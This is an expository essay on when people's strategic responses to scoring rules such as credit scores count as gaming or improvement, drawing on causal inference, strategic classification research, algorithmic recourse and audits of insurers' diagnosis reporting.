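# When the same action is gaming for some people and improvement for others

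## Scores, outcomes and effects that differ from person to person

A score is a number, or a yes-or-no decision, that an institution computes from what it can observe about a person to predict something it cannot observe yet. For example, a credit score predicts how likely someone is to pay back a loan on time, according to *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Lenders use the score to decide whether to offer a mortgage or credit card and at what interest rate, and companies also use it for tenant screening and insurance. Colleges use grades and test results in much the same way, and employers use certificates and work history.

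The institution cares about a target outcome, Y, such as repayment for a lender or skill for a college or an employer. The score is only a proxy for Y. A credit-scoring formula typically uses bill-paying history, unpaid debt, the number and type of accounts, and the share of available credit in use, because they were correlated with repayment in past data. That correlation doesn't show whether a person who changes one of them also changes their own chance of repaying, and most of the difficulty with the word "gaming" comes from this question.

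A higher score usually makes a loan easier to get and often cheaper, so people who know roughly how the formula works have a reason to act on its inputs. One common piece of advice is to open a new card. Experian, one of the large US credit bureaus, explains in *Does Opening a New Credit Card Improve Your Credit Score?* that this can help by lowering credit utilization, which is the credit a person uses divided by the total available to them. Someone who owes $1,000 against a $2,000 limit has a utilization of 50%. A second card with another $2,000 limit lowers that to 25%, even if the person has repaid none of the debt. However, the score does not always go up. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US score, warns on its consumer site, myFICO, that an application can lower a score by a few points and that a new account reduces the average age of a person's accounts.

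A strategic response is a change that a person makes to their features because of how the score works. If the response raises the score and also makes Y better, it is improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of coursework that makes a student better prepared for college and financial discipline that makes repayment more likely. If the response raises the score but leaves Y unchanged, it is gaming. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) gives a fairly clear example, in which a person becomes an authorized user on someone else's long-standing credit card. Their credit history looks better, but their finances may not have changed.

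A response can also backfire, meaning that it makes Y worse, whatever it does to the score. A new card would backfire for a holder who runs up purchases on it, falls behind, and defaults on a loan they would otherwise have repaid. Shrivastava and colleagues rule out backfiring in their model by assuming that raising a feature never lowers the chance of a good outcome.

### How people respond to a published rule

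The formal study of such responses goes by the name of strategic classification, after Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. Their opening example is a school that looks at how many books an applicant's parents own, since that number correlates with success at school. Parents who find out can fill the attic with books nobody reads. In the model, the institution moves first and publishes a rule $f$. Each person, with features $x$, then considers every set of features $x'$ they could move to and picks the one that maximizes

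$$f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is what the resulting decision is worth to them and $c(x, x')$ is what the change costs. If approval is worth $500 to an applicant and getting over the cutoff costs $200, they make the change. If it costs $600, they stay put. The people who respond are therefore the near misses. Shrivastava and colleagues derive this exactly for linear rules under a simple cost function: those within a certain band below the cutoff move, they stop as soon as they reach it, and nobody else changes anything.

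Y is not part of that calculation. The person weighs the decision against what it takes to get it, and considers how the change affects their later repayment or skill only if they happen to know and care. Bong notes a related consequence, that people may go to some expense to meet a program's eligibility rule even when the program will harm them.

Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" more broadly than it is defined above, to cover any permitted method that gives a person an advantage the institution did not intend. In their model, the institution wants to classify people by their *original* features, so a parent who bought books and read them aloud every night would count the same as the parent who filled an attic with them.

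Later work allows for improvement, but Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, that most models assume a single population in which everybody has the same utility function. The exceptions let people differ in their features and qualifications, in how hard it is for them to adapt, or in how well they understand the rule. People can also differ in how the same action affects them, and this matters more for gaming. Two people with the same credit file can open the same card with equal difficulty, and the card can cause one to repay and the other to default.

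### Two outcomes for every person

Stating that difference precisely takes a piece of notation called potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced it for randomized experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) recount in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of frameworks for reasoning about causes. Take one applicant and one action, opening a credit line. Let Y(1) be her outcome if she opens it and Y(0) her outcome if she does not, with 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The individual effect is the difference,

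$$Y(1) - Y(0).$$

The effect of the credit line on a borrower's repayment is +1 if she repays with the line but would default without it, −1 if she defaults with it but would repay without it, and 0 if she would do the same either way.

The subgroup average effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$, is the mean of the individual effects among people who share certain observed features. Statisticians call it the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). The population average effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, is the mean over everyone the institution scores.

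Only one of a person's two outcomes ever happens. If an applicant opens the line and repays, we learn that her Y(1) is 1. To learn her Y(0), we would have to rerun the same months without the line. Wang and colleagues call this obstacle by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Watching her for a second year without the line would not reveal her Y(0), because her job, debts and habits may all have changed by then.

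Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. A lender could choose at random who gets a credit line and compare repayment rates in the two groups. The gap estimates the average effect in the population, but the effect on each individual remains unknown.

An average effect can hide large differences between people. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, imagine twenty members of the family of Zeus who might each receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them received it and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live, save six who would otherwise die, and make no difference to the other eight. A positive average can hide such differences too. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals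 and Individual Treatment Effects*, describe a hypothetical drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse, and they find it unclear whether a regulator should approve it. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, found offsetting effects behind a null average effect in a real credit experiment.

The notation simplifies by treating a person's two outcomes as fixed in advance. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, point out that this assumption is not essential. We can use probabilities instead. An applicant whose chance of repaying rises from 60% to 80% then has an individual effect of +0.2, though she may still default. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, also let the effect on the same person vary over time and between repetitions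 of a study. They show that different reasonable definitions of "the effect" can then give it different signs.

The action also has to be the same for everyone who takes it, as Hernán and Robins stress with the example of surgeons of unequal skill. Getting a card at 12% interest and getting a store card at 30% are arguably different actions with the same name. And one person's outcome must not depend on what others do.

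### Observed features and unobserved factors

One reason the same action can affect two people differently is that they start with different observed features. An applicant who already has debt has less room for another monthly payment than one who has none, and the lender can see from the file which applicant has debt.

The other reason an action's effect differs from person to person is that people differ in ways their files don't record. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, write U for all the factors a model leaves out. Once U is fixed, the model determines what a person's outcome would be after any change to their features. The paper's formal test for gaming, however, averages over everyone. Two applicants with identical files may have quite different U. One has irregular income and uses the credit line to avoid missing a payment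 when less money comes in, while the other uses it to overspend on furniture.

Unobserved factors can do more than add some scatter around the subgroup average. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, shows this with a small model in which a person's effect is

$$1 + x + z,$$

where the analyst sees $x$ and does not see $z$. Both are normally distributed, $x$ with variance 1 and $z$ with variance 9. If their correlation is −1/3, then $z$ on average cancels $x$ exactly, and the subgroup average effect is +1 for every value of $x$. An analyst with perfect estimates would report the same benefit for every subgroup. Yet among people with any given $x$, the individual effects follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 8, which puts about 36% of them below zero. More than a third of the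 people in each subgroup are worse off, and no amount of sorting by $x$ will find them.

The difference between the two reasons matters to an institution because it can write a rule that treats applicants with debt differently from those without, but not one that refers to U.

### One hundred applicants

A made-up example contains both kinds of difference. One hundred applicants learn that opening a new credit line raises their score, and all of them open one on the same terms. Each gains 20 points, though real gains would vary and some applicants' scores would fall. Only half of them had debt beforehand. The table sorts the applicants by how the credit line affects their repayment.

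| Effect of the line | Repays without it | Repays with it | Individual effect | No debt | Has debt | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improved | no | yes | +1 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Harmed | yes | no | −1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always repays | yes | yes | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Never repays | no | no | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | | | | 50 | 50 | 100 |

These four rows are familiar in epidemiology, where the outcome is disease instead of default. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching the subject, calls them the "preventive", "causal", "immune" and "doomed" response types. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* credits the scheme to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins.

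Without the line, the 30 applicants who always repay and the 20 whom the line harms would repay, for a total of 50 out of 100. With it, 60 would repay. The population average effect is therefore +0.10, or ten more repayments per hundred applicants. Among applicants without debt, repayments rise from 10 to 35 out of 50, a subgroup average effect of +0.50. Among those with debt, repayments fall from 40 to 25 out of 50, an effect of −0.30.

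Without the line, applicants with debt repay far more often (80%) than applicants without debt (20%), which looks backwards. That could happen if a lender has already vetted the people with debt, while many of the others have never handled credit. The pattern is a bit stylized, but the effects are calculated the same way without it.

Debt explains much of the variation in effects, but far from all of it. Of the 50 people with debt, 5 improve, 20 are harmed and 25 are unaffected, and a lender that observes only debt can't tell them apart when they apply. Their later outcomes don't reveal the effects either. Of all 100 people, the lender sees that 60 repaid and 40 defaulted, but it can't tell which 30 repaid because of the line or which 20 defaulted because of it. The scores don't help, because everyone's rose by the same 20 points.

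Gaming, by definition, raises the score and leaves the target outcome unchanged, but the definition doesn't specify whose outcome to look at. Podimata uses extra credit cards as an example of gaming because they do not make anyone more creditworthy, and opening a line of credit is much the same act. In the table, that act turns 30 defaults into repayments. If we look at applicants one by one, 50 of them raised their scores with no change in repayment, including 30 who would have repaid anyway. We could instead look at all hundred applicants as a group, which the scoring rule has made repay more often, even counting the 20 new defaults.

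## The view that gaming is a property of actions

A lender could also classify the act itself, regardless of which of the hundred applicants does it. For example, opening a credit line would count as gaming and paying down a balance as improvement. People often talk this way, including in much of the research.

The practical case for this view is strong. A lender can publish a list of the actions it counts as gaming before anyone applies, and treat everyone alike. An auditor can check from the files whether the lender followed the list. An applicant who loses points can dispute a fact, such as whether they opened a particular account. Nobody has to guess what the applicant would have done without the credit line.

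Publishing the list raises the worry that people will exploit it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, answer that secrecy isn't a robust alternative, because the decisions themselves reveal the rule, and until they do, insiders who know it have an advantage over outsiders. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, go further and argue that even with substantial disclosure, people can game decision algorithms in only a narrow range of situations.

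The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, define gaming as a purposeful change in behavior that affects an algorithm's estimate without changing the target outcome, which they call the "key characteristic." Suppose an insurer estimates health from food purchases and Fitbit data. A customer who starts to exercise and eat well isn't gaming, because her health changes along with the estimate. But a customer is gaming if he buys carrots he never eats and straps his Fitbit to his dog, even if he gets some trivial health benefit from it.

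Read strictly, that definition is about what happens to one particular person, but the article's everyday examples classify whole activities. Bambauer and Zarsky count high schoolers who take SAT prep courses as gaming, along with prospective home buyers who start using credit cards and dutifully paying them off, because they think neither activity makes anyone better prepared or more responsible. That may well be true of most people, but it is an empirical claim about everyone who does these things. They cite a newspaper opinion piece to support the claim about SAT courses and give no evidence for the one about credit cards.

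### Naming the effort you want

Kleinberg and Raghavan work out what a designer can do with such a list. In their main example, a student divides a fixed budget of effort between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers. The teacher sees only two features, the test score and the homework score. If $x_j$ is the effort that goes into action $j$, feature $i$ comes out as

$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\, x_j\Big),$$

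where $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much a unit of that effort contributes and $f_i$ is an increasing function with diminishing returns. The teacher wants all the effort to go into studying, and the question is whether any grading rule can bring that about.

Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If points add up and the two scores count equally, an hour of studying is worth 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying is worth 3, so the student studies, even though studying is the slower way to raise either score. If only the test counts, the student cheats, because an hour of studying is then worth only 2 points.

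Reweighting doesn't always work. If cheating and copying each yielded 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, get the same two scores, and have 12 minutes left over. No rule that rewards higher scores could then get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle, and that whenever any rule that rewards higher features works, a weighted sum works too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule or what causes what.

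Naming actions in advance is therefore useful, but the list comes from the evaluator's opinion about which effort is valuable. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the testing expert Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Advocates of high-stakes tests want to see three of them (working more effectively, teaching more and working harder). Cheating is at the other end, and reallocation, alignment and coaching are in between and much harder to classify. Kleinberg and Raghavan's equations don't include what the student learns, or the possibility that an hour of studying teaches one student more than another.

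### Sorting by cause

Other models use causality to sort actions into gaming and improvement. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) splits a person's features into causal ones, which affect Y, and correlative ones, which are only correlated with it. Y depends on the causal features and on unobserved factors U.

The split is right about non-causal features. If the number of books in a house has no effect on how a child does at school, then filling the attic with books is gaming for every family that does it. But calling a feature causal means only that changing it can change Y for somebody, and the effect may be good for one person and bad for another. Horowitz and Rosenfeld put no restriction on how Y depends on causal features and U, and they are careful not to equate a change in Y with an improvement.

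One of their experiments shows why. Using data on spam, they took a causal feature and reversed its effect outside the range of the original data, so that some helped but too much hurt. A method that anticipated strategic responses but ignored their effect on Y turned 7.2% of cases from positive to negative and reached 84% accuracy. The method that modeled the effect did so in 0.1% of cases and reached about 92%. The split doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. As they moved random features to the wrong side, accuracy fell slowly, and even with every feature on the wrong side it was no worse than that of the method that ignored causes.

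*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) labels actions rather than features. It counts opening credit lines as manipulation, along with cheating on tests and making cosmetic edits to a résumé. Each action has a cost and raises the score by a random amount, and improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further. Only the score gain is random. Everyone who chooses improvement ends up qualified, and manipulation never changes anyone's qualification. The model therefore cannot represent the 30 applicants in the earlier table who repay because of the credit line.

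*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this a little. In its model, an attempt to improve succeeds only with some probability $q$. If the attempt fails, the person's features get slightly better but her true label stays the same. By this report's definitions, a person whose score rises this way has gamed. Xie and colleagues call it failed improvement, which makes sense if the term describes what she tried to do.

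### When one label fits everyone

There is a case where the action view is exactly right. Suppose that

$$Y = g(X) + U,$$

and that U stays put when a person changes X. Someone who moves from $x$ to $x'$ then has an individual effect of

$$[g(x') + U] - [g(x) + U] = g(x') - g(x).$$

U cancels, so if a course adds 10 points of skill for one student, it adds 10 points for every student who starts from the same $x$, however much they differ in ways the file doesn't record. The effect can still depend on $x$, but $x$ is in the file, so the rule can account for it. An institution that has estimated the average effect for a subgroup has therefore also estimated the effect for each person in it, because the two are equal.

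The converse also holds. Suppose the effect of moving from some baseline $x_0$ to any other $x$ is the same for everyone. Then each person's outcome at $x$ is her outcome at $x_0$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. This is the additive form, with her outcome at $x_0$ as U. A label like "improvement" requires only that the effect is positive for everyone, even if its size varies.

Even that fails if U can change whether the action raises or lowers Y, as with the two applicants who have identical files but only one of whom overspends. If Y is the money left each month for a loan payment, the credit line might add $50 for one and subtract $80 for the other, so no single label for "opening a credit line" is right for both.

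A milder failure occurs when the outcome is a yes-or-no event. Suppose the additive form holds for a student's readiness, a remedial course adds 10 points to it, and passing the next course requires 60. With the remedial course, a student at 55 now passes, but a student at 30 still fails and a student at 75 would have passed anyway. If the remedial course raised all three placement scores, it was improvement for the student at 55 and gaming for the other two.

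The course lowers nobody's readiness, so the label can be wrong about whether it helps a student but not about whether it hurts one. Some of the problem also comes from treating the result as a yes or a no. If luck plays a part and we look at each student's chance of passing, all three gain something, though the one near the cutoff probably gains the most.

### A cutoff that is safe for everyone

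Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, show that an institution can sometimes work around not seeing U. They define an ambiguous region, the set of causal-feature values for which a person's qualification depends on U.

A small example has the same form as their simulations, with weights that keep the arithmetic easy. There is one causal feature $x$, U is either 0 or 1, and a person qualifies if

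$$x + 2U - 1 \ge 0.$$

People with U = 1 qualify when $x \ge -1$, and people with U = 0 qualify only when $x \ge 1$, so values of $x$ from −1 up to but not including 1 are ambiguous.

Now let the institution accept people only from $x = 1$, where everyone qualifies whatever their U. People in the ambiguous region who can afford it move up to 1, and they are then all qualified. People below −1 either stay where they are, in which case the institution is right to reject them, or go all the way to 1 and become qualified as well. The institution makes no mistakes and never has to find out anyone's U. Góis and colleagues prove this in general: for any budget above some finite threshold (2 in the example, the width of the region), there is a classifier using only causal features that has zero error after people respond. Their assumptions are:

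- Causal features and U fully determine Y. There is an underlying score, continuous in the causal features, and a person qualifies when it is at least zero.
- Moving the causal features in the favorable direction never lowers that score, and the favorable direction is the same for every value of U.
- From any point in the ambiguous region, a move of bounded size leads to a point where everyone qualifies.
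- The cost of a move is its distance (in one of the standard $L_p$ norms), and people's budget covers the widest gap they would have to cross.

The assumption of a common favorable direction rules out backfiring. If a borrower repays without a credit line but defaults with one, her underlying score falls as her feature rises. With enough borrowers like her, there may be no safe cutoff. Also, if people could move by only 1 instead of 2, someone at −0.5 with U = 1, who already qualifies, couldn't reach the cutoff, and the institution would wrongly reject her. Góis and colleagues list the bounded region and the effort people can make as limitations.

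Gaming can also occur under a rule that makes no mistakes. If the person at −0.5 has a budget of 2, she uses 1.5 of it to move to 1, and her Y doesn't change because she was already qualified. By the definitions used here she has gamed, even though the feature is causal. Góis and colleagues wouldn't call this gaming, because they use the word only for effort spent on features that don't affect Y. Someone else at −0.5 with U = 0 makes the same move and becomes qualified because of it. The institution no longer needs to tell the two apart, but the person who was already qualified still has to use 1.5 of her budget.

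### Labels that can only get better

Shrivastava and colleagues don't sort features or actions. They write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that a person with features $x$ is qualified, and they assume that raising a feature never lowers $\eta(x)$. In their model, people respond to the rule only by raising features.

They also assume that someone who moves to $x'$ has the same chance of a good outcome as the people who were at $x'$ all along. This is a strong assumption for credit. One of their datasets covers applicants for home equity credit, and one of its favorable features is low credit utilization, which a person can achieve just by opening a second card. The model then assigns that person the same repayment prospects as people whose utilization was low to begin with.

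Nobody has observed outcomes after the response, so Shrivastava and colleagues construct them. Anyone who was qualified before stays qualified. Anyone who was unqualified becomes qualified with probability

$$p = \frac{\eta(x') - \eta(x)}{1 - \eta(x)},$$

which is exactly what it takes for the share of qualified people to come out at $\eta(x')$.

We can apply this to the hundred applicants, for a lender that doesn't record debt. Repayment was 50% without the credit line and 60% with it, so $p = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The 50 who would have repaid still do, and 10 of the other 50 join them, for a total of 60. The table also had 60 repayments, but with 30 people improved and 20 harmed, so both accounts fit the same $\eta$.

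So the assumption that $\eta$ never falls isn't enough to rule out backfiring. It rules out a lower average at any $x$. The rule that qualified people stay qualified is what protects each individual, and it is part of how the labels are built. Shrivastava and colleagues do report checking that no qualified person came out unqualified, but this is a check on their code and not evidence about borrowers. (Statisticians call a no-harm assumption of this kind monotonicity.)

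How we pair the outcomes before and after doesn't affect the expected error rate, since a person at $x'$ is qualified with probability $\eta(x')$ under any pairing. It does affect the number of people who improve. On the home equity data, 92 test applicants respond to the new classifier and 47 of them go from unqualified to qualified. The expected error would be the same if 52 had improved and 5 others had gone from qualified to unqualified. The 47 is a net gain, and it equals the number of people who improve only because nobody becomes unqualified in this construction.

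A lender that records debt would see that repayment among applicants with debt falls from 80% to 50%. This makes $p$ negative, so the construction can't be applied to them. Whether the assumption looks reasonable therefore depends partly on which variables the lender records.

### Describing the action more finely

A defender of the action view can reply that all of this comes from describing actions too coarsely, because "opening a credit line" covers two different actions. Of the people in the table who open a line while carrying no debt, 25 improve, 25 are unaffected, and none are harmed. Opening a line while carrying debt is harmful on average.

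I think this is a good reply, as far as it goes.

Debt is in the file, so the lender can still publish the rule and an auditor can still check it. The rule also steers the lender away from the applicants most at risk.

Using separate labels for people with and without debt doesn't fit more people, though. With one label for all hundred applicants, the best choice is "gaming", which fits the 50 whose repayment doesn't change. With separate labels, the best choice in each group fits 25 out of 50, so the total is still 50.

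The defender can keep adding any conditions the lender can verify, such as steady income or an account older than five years. But with each added condition, fewer people share each description, which makes its average effect harder to estimate. People can also change their behavior in response to each new condition. An applicant with debt might borrow from a relative to clear her balance the week before she applies, and so count as debt-free.

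A description can also include what people do with the credit line, as in "opening a line and drawing on it only when a paycheck is late", since that is still conduct. Bambauer and Zarsky's carrot example works the same way: the insurer can see the purchase, but the purchase is gaming because nobody ate the carrots. But a lender would learn how someone uses a credit line months after deciding on the loan, if at all. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's setting, the evaluator sees only features, not the actions behind them, so a list of finely described actions may be correct but impossible to enforce.

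Even describing how borrowers use a credit line doesn't separate all of them. Two borrowers might both draw on the line only when a paycheck is late, though one of them would have repaid without it. To tell them apart, the description has to include something like "opening a line when she would otherwise have defaulted". That reads like a description of an action, but it includes her outcome without the line, so whoever applies it has to make the guess that the list was supposed to avoid. The defender can keep refining a description as long as someone can check it without knowing what would have happened otherwise, but once checking it requires that knowledge, the label is about the individual.

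## The view that gaming is a property of the individual's response

If the label depends on what would have happened to one person anyway, we can drop the list of actions and define gaming person by person. Say an applicant changes her features from $x$ to $x'$ because of how the score works, and write $Y(x, U)$ for her target outcome given her features and the unobserved factors U. She has gamed if her score goes up and

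$$Y(x', U) - Y(x, U) = 0.$$

A positive difference would make the response an improvement, and a negative one would mean that it backfired.

The same U appears in both terms, so if she found a better job in the spring and would have found it either way, both terms include the job.

On this view, the same act of opening a credit line is improvement for 30 of the hundred applicants who do it and gaming for 50, and it backfires for the other 20.

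The definition adds something only if an action's effect differs between people. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives dummy credit card accounts as its example of gaming, but in its model a given action changes everybody's outcome by the same amount.

When effects differ, there is a good reason to judge gaming person by person. "Gaming" is usually an accusation that a particular person got the points without becoming a better risk. Any of the 30 people who repay only because of the line can fully rebut that accusation, even if opening a line does nothing for most people. The individual definition also counts gains and losses separately, because helping 30 people does not compensate the 20 whom the line harmed.

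This view counts a reliable borrower who opens a card to get over a cutoff as a gamer, just like one who will never repay. That is a bit awkward, because 30 of the 50 gamers would have repaid anyway. A lender loses nothing by approving those 30, and the extra 20 points arguably made their scores more accurate. Only the other 20, who never repay, cost it money. I think a defender of the view should accept this and say that gaming isn't always wrong and doesn't always lead to a bad decision.

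### Advice that has to change the outcome

The individual view has a practical use in algorithmic recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to be accepted. Most methods look for the cheapest change that flips the decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, point out that this can amount to advice on how to fool the model, and they require the advice to make the target outcome itself likely to be good. Their method recommends the cheapest action $a$ for which

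$$P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x^{\text{pre}})$$

reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. Here $x^{\text{pre}}$ is the person's features before acting, $do(a)$ means that she carries out the action, and $Y^{\text{post}}$ is her outcome afterwards.

König and colleagues define "improvement" a little more loosely than above. They count any good outcome after the action, even if it would have happened anyway, so someone who always repays counts as a success. Their method partly corrects for this by searching for the least burdensome action. If doing nothing is an option and carries no burden, the method recommends an action only when doing nothing would leave the probability of a good outcome below the chosen level. The action must then raise that probability for people who share the individual's features.

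The running example is a hospital that admits visitors whom a model predicts to be free of Covid. In the simulation, 91% of people are free of Covid if vaccinated and infected if not. The reverse is true for the other 9%, which is presumably a side effect of how the equation is written and not a claim about vaccines. Symptoms match infection 95% of the time, and the fitted model admits anyone without symptoms. The simulation sets the cost of hiding symptoms at 0.1 and the cost of getting vaccinated at 0.5, so people who want to be admitted are advised to take cough drops. Nobody's infection status changes, and the model's accuracy on the people who follow the advice drops from about 95% to about 5%.

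Now take an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms. The individualized version of the method works in three steps:

1. It infers what her features imply about U. An unvaccinated person with symptoms is almost certainly infected, so there is a 99.5% chance that she belongs to the majority whom vaccination protects.
2. It sets her vaccination status to "yes" and keeps that inference about U.
3. It runs the equations forward, which gives a 99.5% chance that she will be free of Covid.

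This requires a full structural model, meaning every equation and the distribution of every unobserved factor. The subgroup version needs only a causal graph, which shows what affects what, and the assumption that no unobserved factor affects more than one of the variables. But it can use only features that the action doesn't change. Vaccination changes symptoms, so the subgroup version can't use the visitor's symptoms and gives the population figure of 91%.

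The term "individualized" is slightly too strong, because the method calculates an average over people with the same features. Two visitors with the same features both get 99.5%, even though vaccination would harm about one in 200 such people.

König and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each, and gave the methods the correct causal knowledge. They compared both versions with two kinds of acceptance-focused advice: counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change in features that flips the decision, and causal recourse, which also accounts for how one feature affects another. The table shows the share of people with a good outcome after following the advice, with ranges covering target levels from 75% to 95%.

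| Dataset | Acceptance-focused advice | Individualized ICR | Subgroup ICR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three features, all causal | 41–49% | 79–95% | 75–94% |
| Three features, one non-causal | 17–25% | 77–96% | 69–94% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 94–98% | 93–97% |
| Covid screening | 0–1% | 81–95% | 61–90% |

The skill data gives the clearest result. There, the acceptance-focused advice was to polish one's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for instance by adding more commits (saved changes). In the simulation, this has no effect on skill. Practically nobody who followed the advice was skilled afterwards, so practically nobody had been skilled before, and the 94–98% must be people whose own outcome changed. But in the second dataset, some of the people with good outcomes may have been qualified all along.

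Real improvement took more work. At the 95% level, individualized advice on the skill data had an average cost of 11.23, against 0.11 for causal recourse. These figures come from an assumed cost function that assigns 5 to a step up in education and 0.0001 to a commit, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but a degree is obviously more work than a few commits. An applicant who only wants the job might reasonably prefer the easier advice, if it keeps working.

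### Whether the advice survives being followed

Padding a GitHub profile often stops working because companies retrain their models. If many applicants do it, the next model will give profiles less weight. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, ask when a model retrained on people who followed advice on how to get accepted will still accept them. They prove that, without unobserved confounders, the advice can stop working for only two reasons. The advice may be to change an effect of the target outcome, as GitHub activity is an effect of skill. Or the decision or the advice may use such an effect as an input, even if the advice is to change a cause.

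The second problem is more surprising, and the example of it also shows how someone can game by getting a degree. Half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant has an unobserved level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with one are qualified if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified ones are. The model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects exactly the people with no degree and no GitHub activity, whose autonomy is 0.55 or less.

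Suppose they all get degrees and, like everyone with a degree, become active on GitHub. The degree qualifies only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 0.1/0.55, or about 18% of them. The old model accepts all the newcomers because 55% of the original degree holders are qualified. By the individual definition, about 82% of the newcomers have gamed the model by getting a degree. Once newcomers make up a fifth of degree holders, the qualified share falls to about 48%, and a retrained model rejects every degree holder, including the original ones.

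The individualized version of ICR uses the missing GitHub activity as evidence about autonomy and estimates these applicants' chance of success at 18%. Because a degree changes GitHub activity, the subgroup version can't use it and estimates 55%. With a target of 50%, only the subgroup version would recommend the degree.

König and colleagues also find conditions under which advice to change only causes is safe. One is that the unobserved factors are drawn afresh between the two applications, as with a patient's mood on the day of an examination. Another is that these factors simply add to the outcome. In their experiments, which covered five kinds of simulated equations and a college admissions model fitted to real data, the acceptance rate for people who followed improvement-focused advice never fell after retraining. In the admissions model, the rate for those who followed acceptance-focused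 advice fell by nearly 80%.

That is good evidence against acceptance-focused advice, although the experimenters chose costs that made the non-causal feature more attractive to change. It is weaker evidence about mixed effects. The admissions model is linear with additive noise, so a given change in a causal feature has the same effect on every student's grades. Labeling each action as gaming or improvement would have worked just as well in that model.

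### Gaming as a disposition

"She's gaming the system" can also describe what someone is inclined to do. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study gaming in this sense. Their main example is US health insurers, which the government pays according to the diagnoses they report for their enrollees, and which can therefore profit from reporting too many. Each insurer $p$ has a true diagnosis rate $d^*_p$ and chooses a reported rate $d$ to maximize

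$$R(d) - \lambda_p\, c(d - d^*_p),$$

where $R$ is the payout, $c$ is the cost of exaggerating, and $\lambda_p$ measures the insurer's unwillingness to game. The lower $\lambda_p$ is, the more it exaggerates.

An auditor sees the reported rate but not the true one. A reported rate of 10% could come from an insurer that is reluctant to game and has many sick enrollees, or from one that is eager to game and has few. Chang and colleagues prove that the reported rate therefore gives only a lower bound on $\lambda_p$, and that this bound is exact if none of the reported diagnoses are real.

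Ranking insurers by that bound can be badly wrong. Let $R(d) = d$ and $c(z) = z^2$. The best report is then $d^*_p + 1/(2\lambda_p)$, and the lower bound is 1 divided by twice the reported rate.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwillingness to game, $\lambda$ | 10 | 30 |
| True diagnosis rate | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower bound on $\lambda$ | 5 | 3.66 |
| Rate it would report with the other's enrollees | 17% | 6.7% |

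Insurer 1 exaggerates by 5 points and Insurer 2 by 1.7, but Insurer 2 has the lower bound and looks worse because its enrollees are sicker. The last row corrects for this by comparing the insurers on the same enrollees, and Insurer 1 always reports more (10% against 6.7%, or 17% against 13.7%). Chang and colleagues prove that this comparison always recovers the true order in their model. To estimate it from data, an auditor has to observe every enrollee characteristic that matters, and the insurers must have enrollees similar enough to compare.

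In simulations of 20 agents with very different populations, seven audits guided by one such method caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for a method that looks for outliers. When the populations were similar, the outlier method did about as well.

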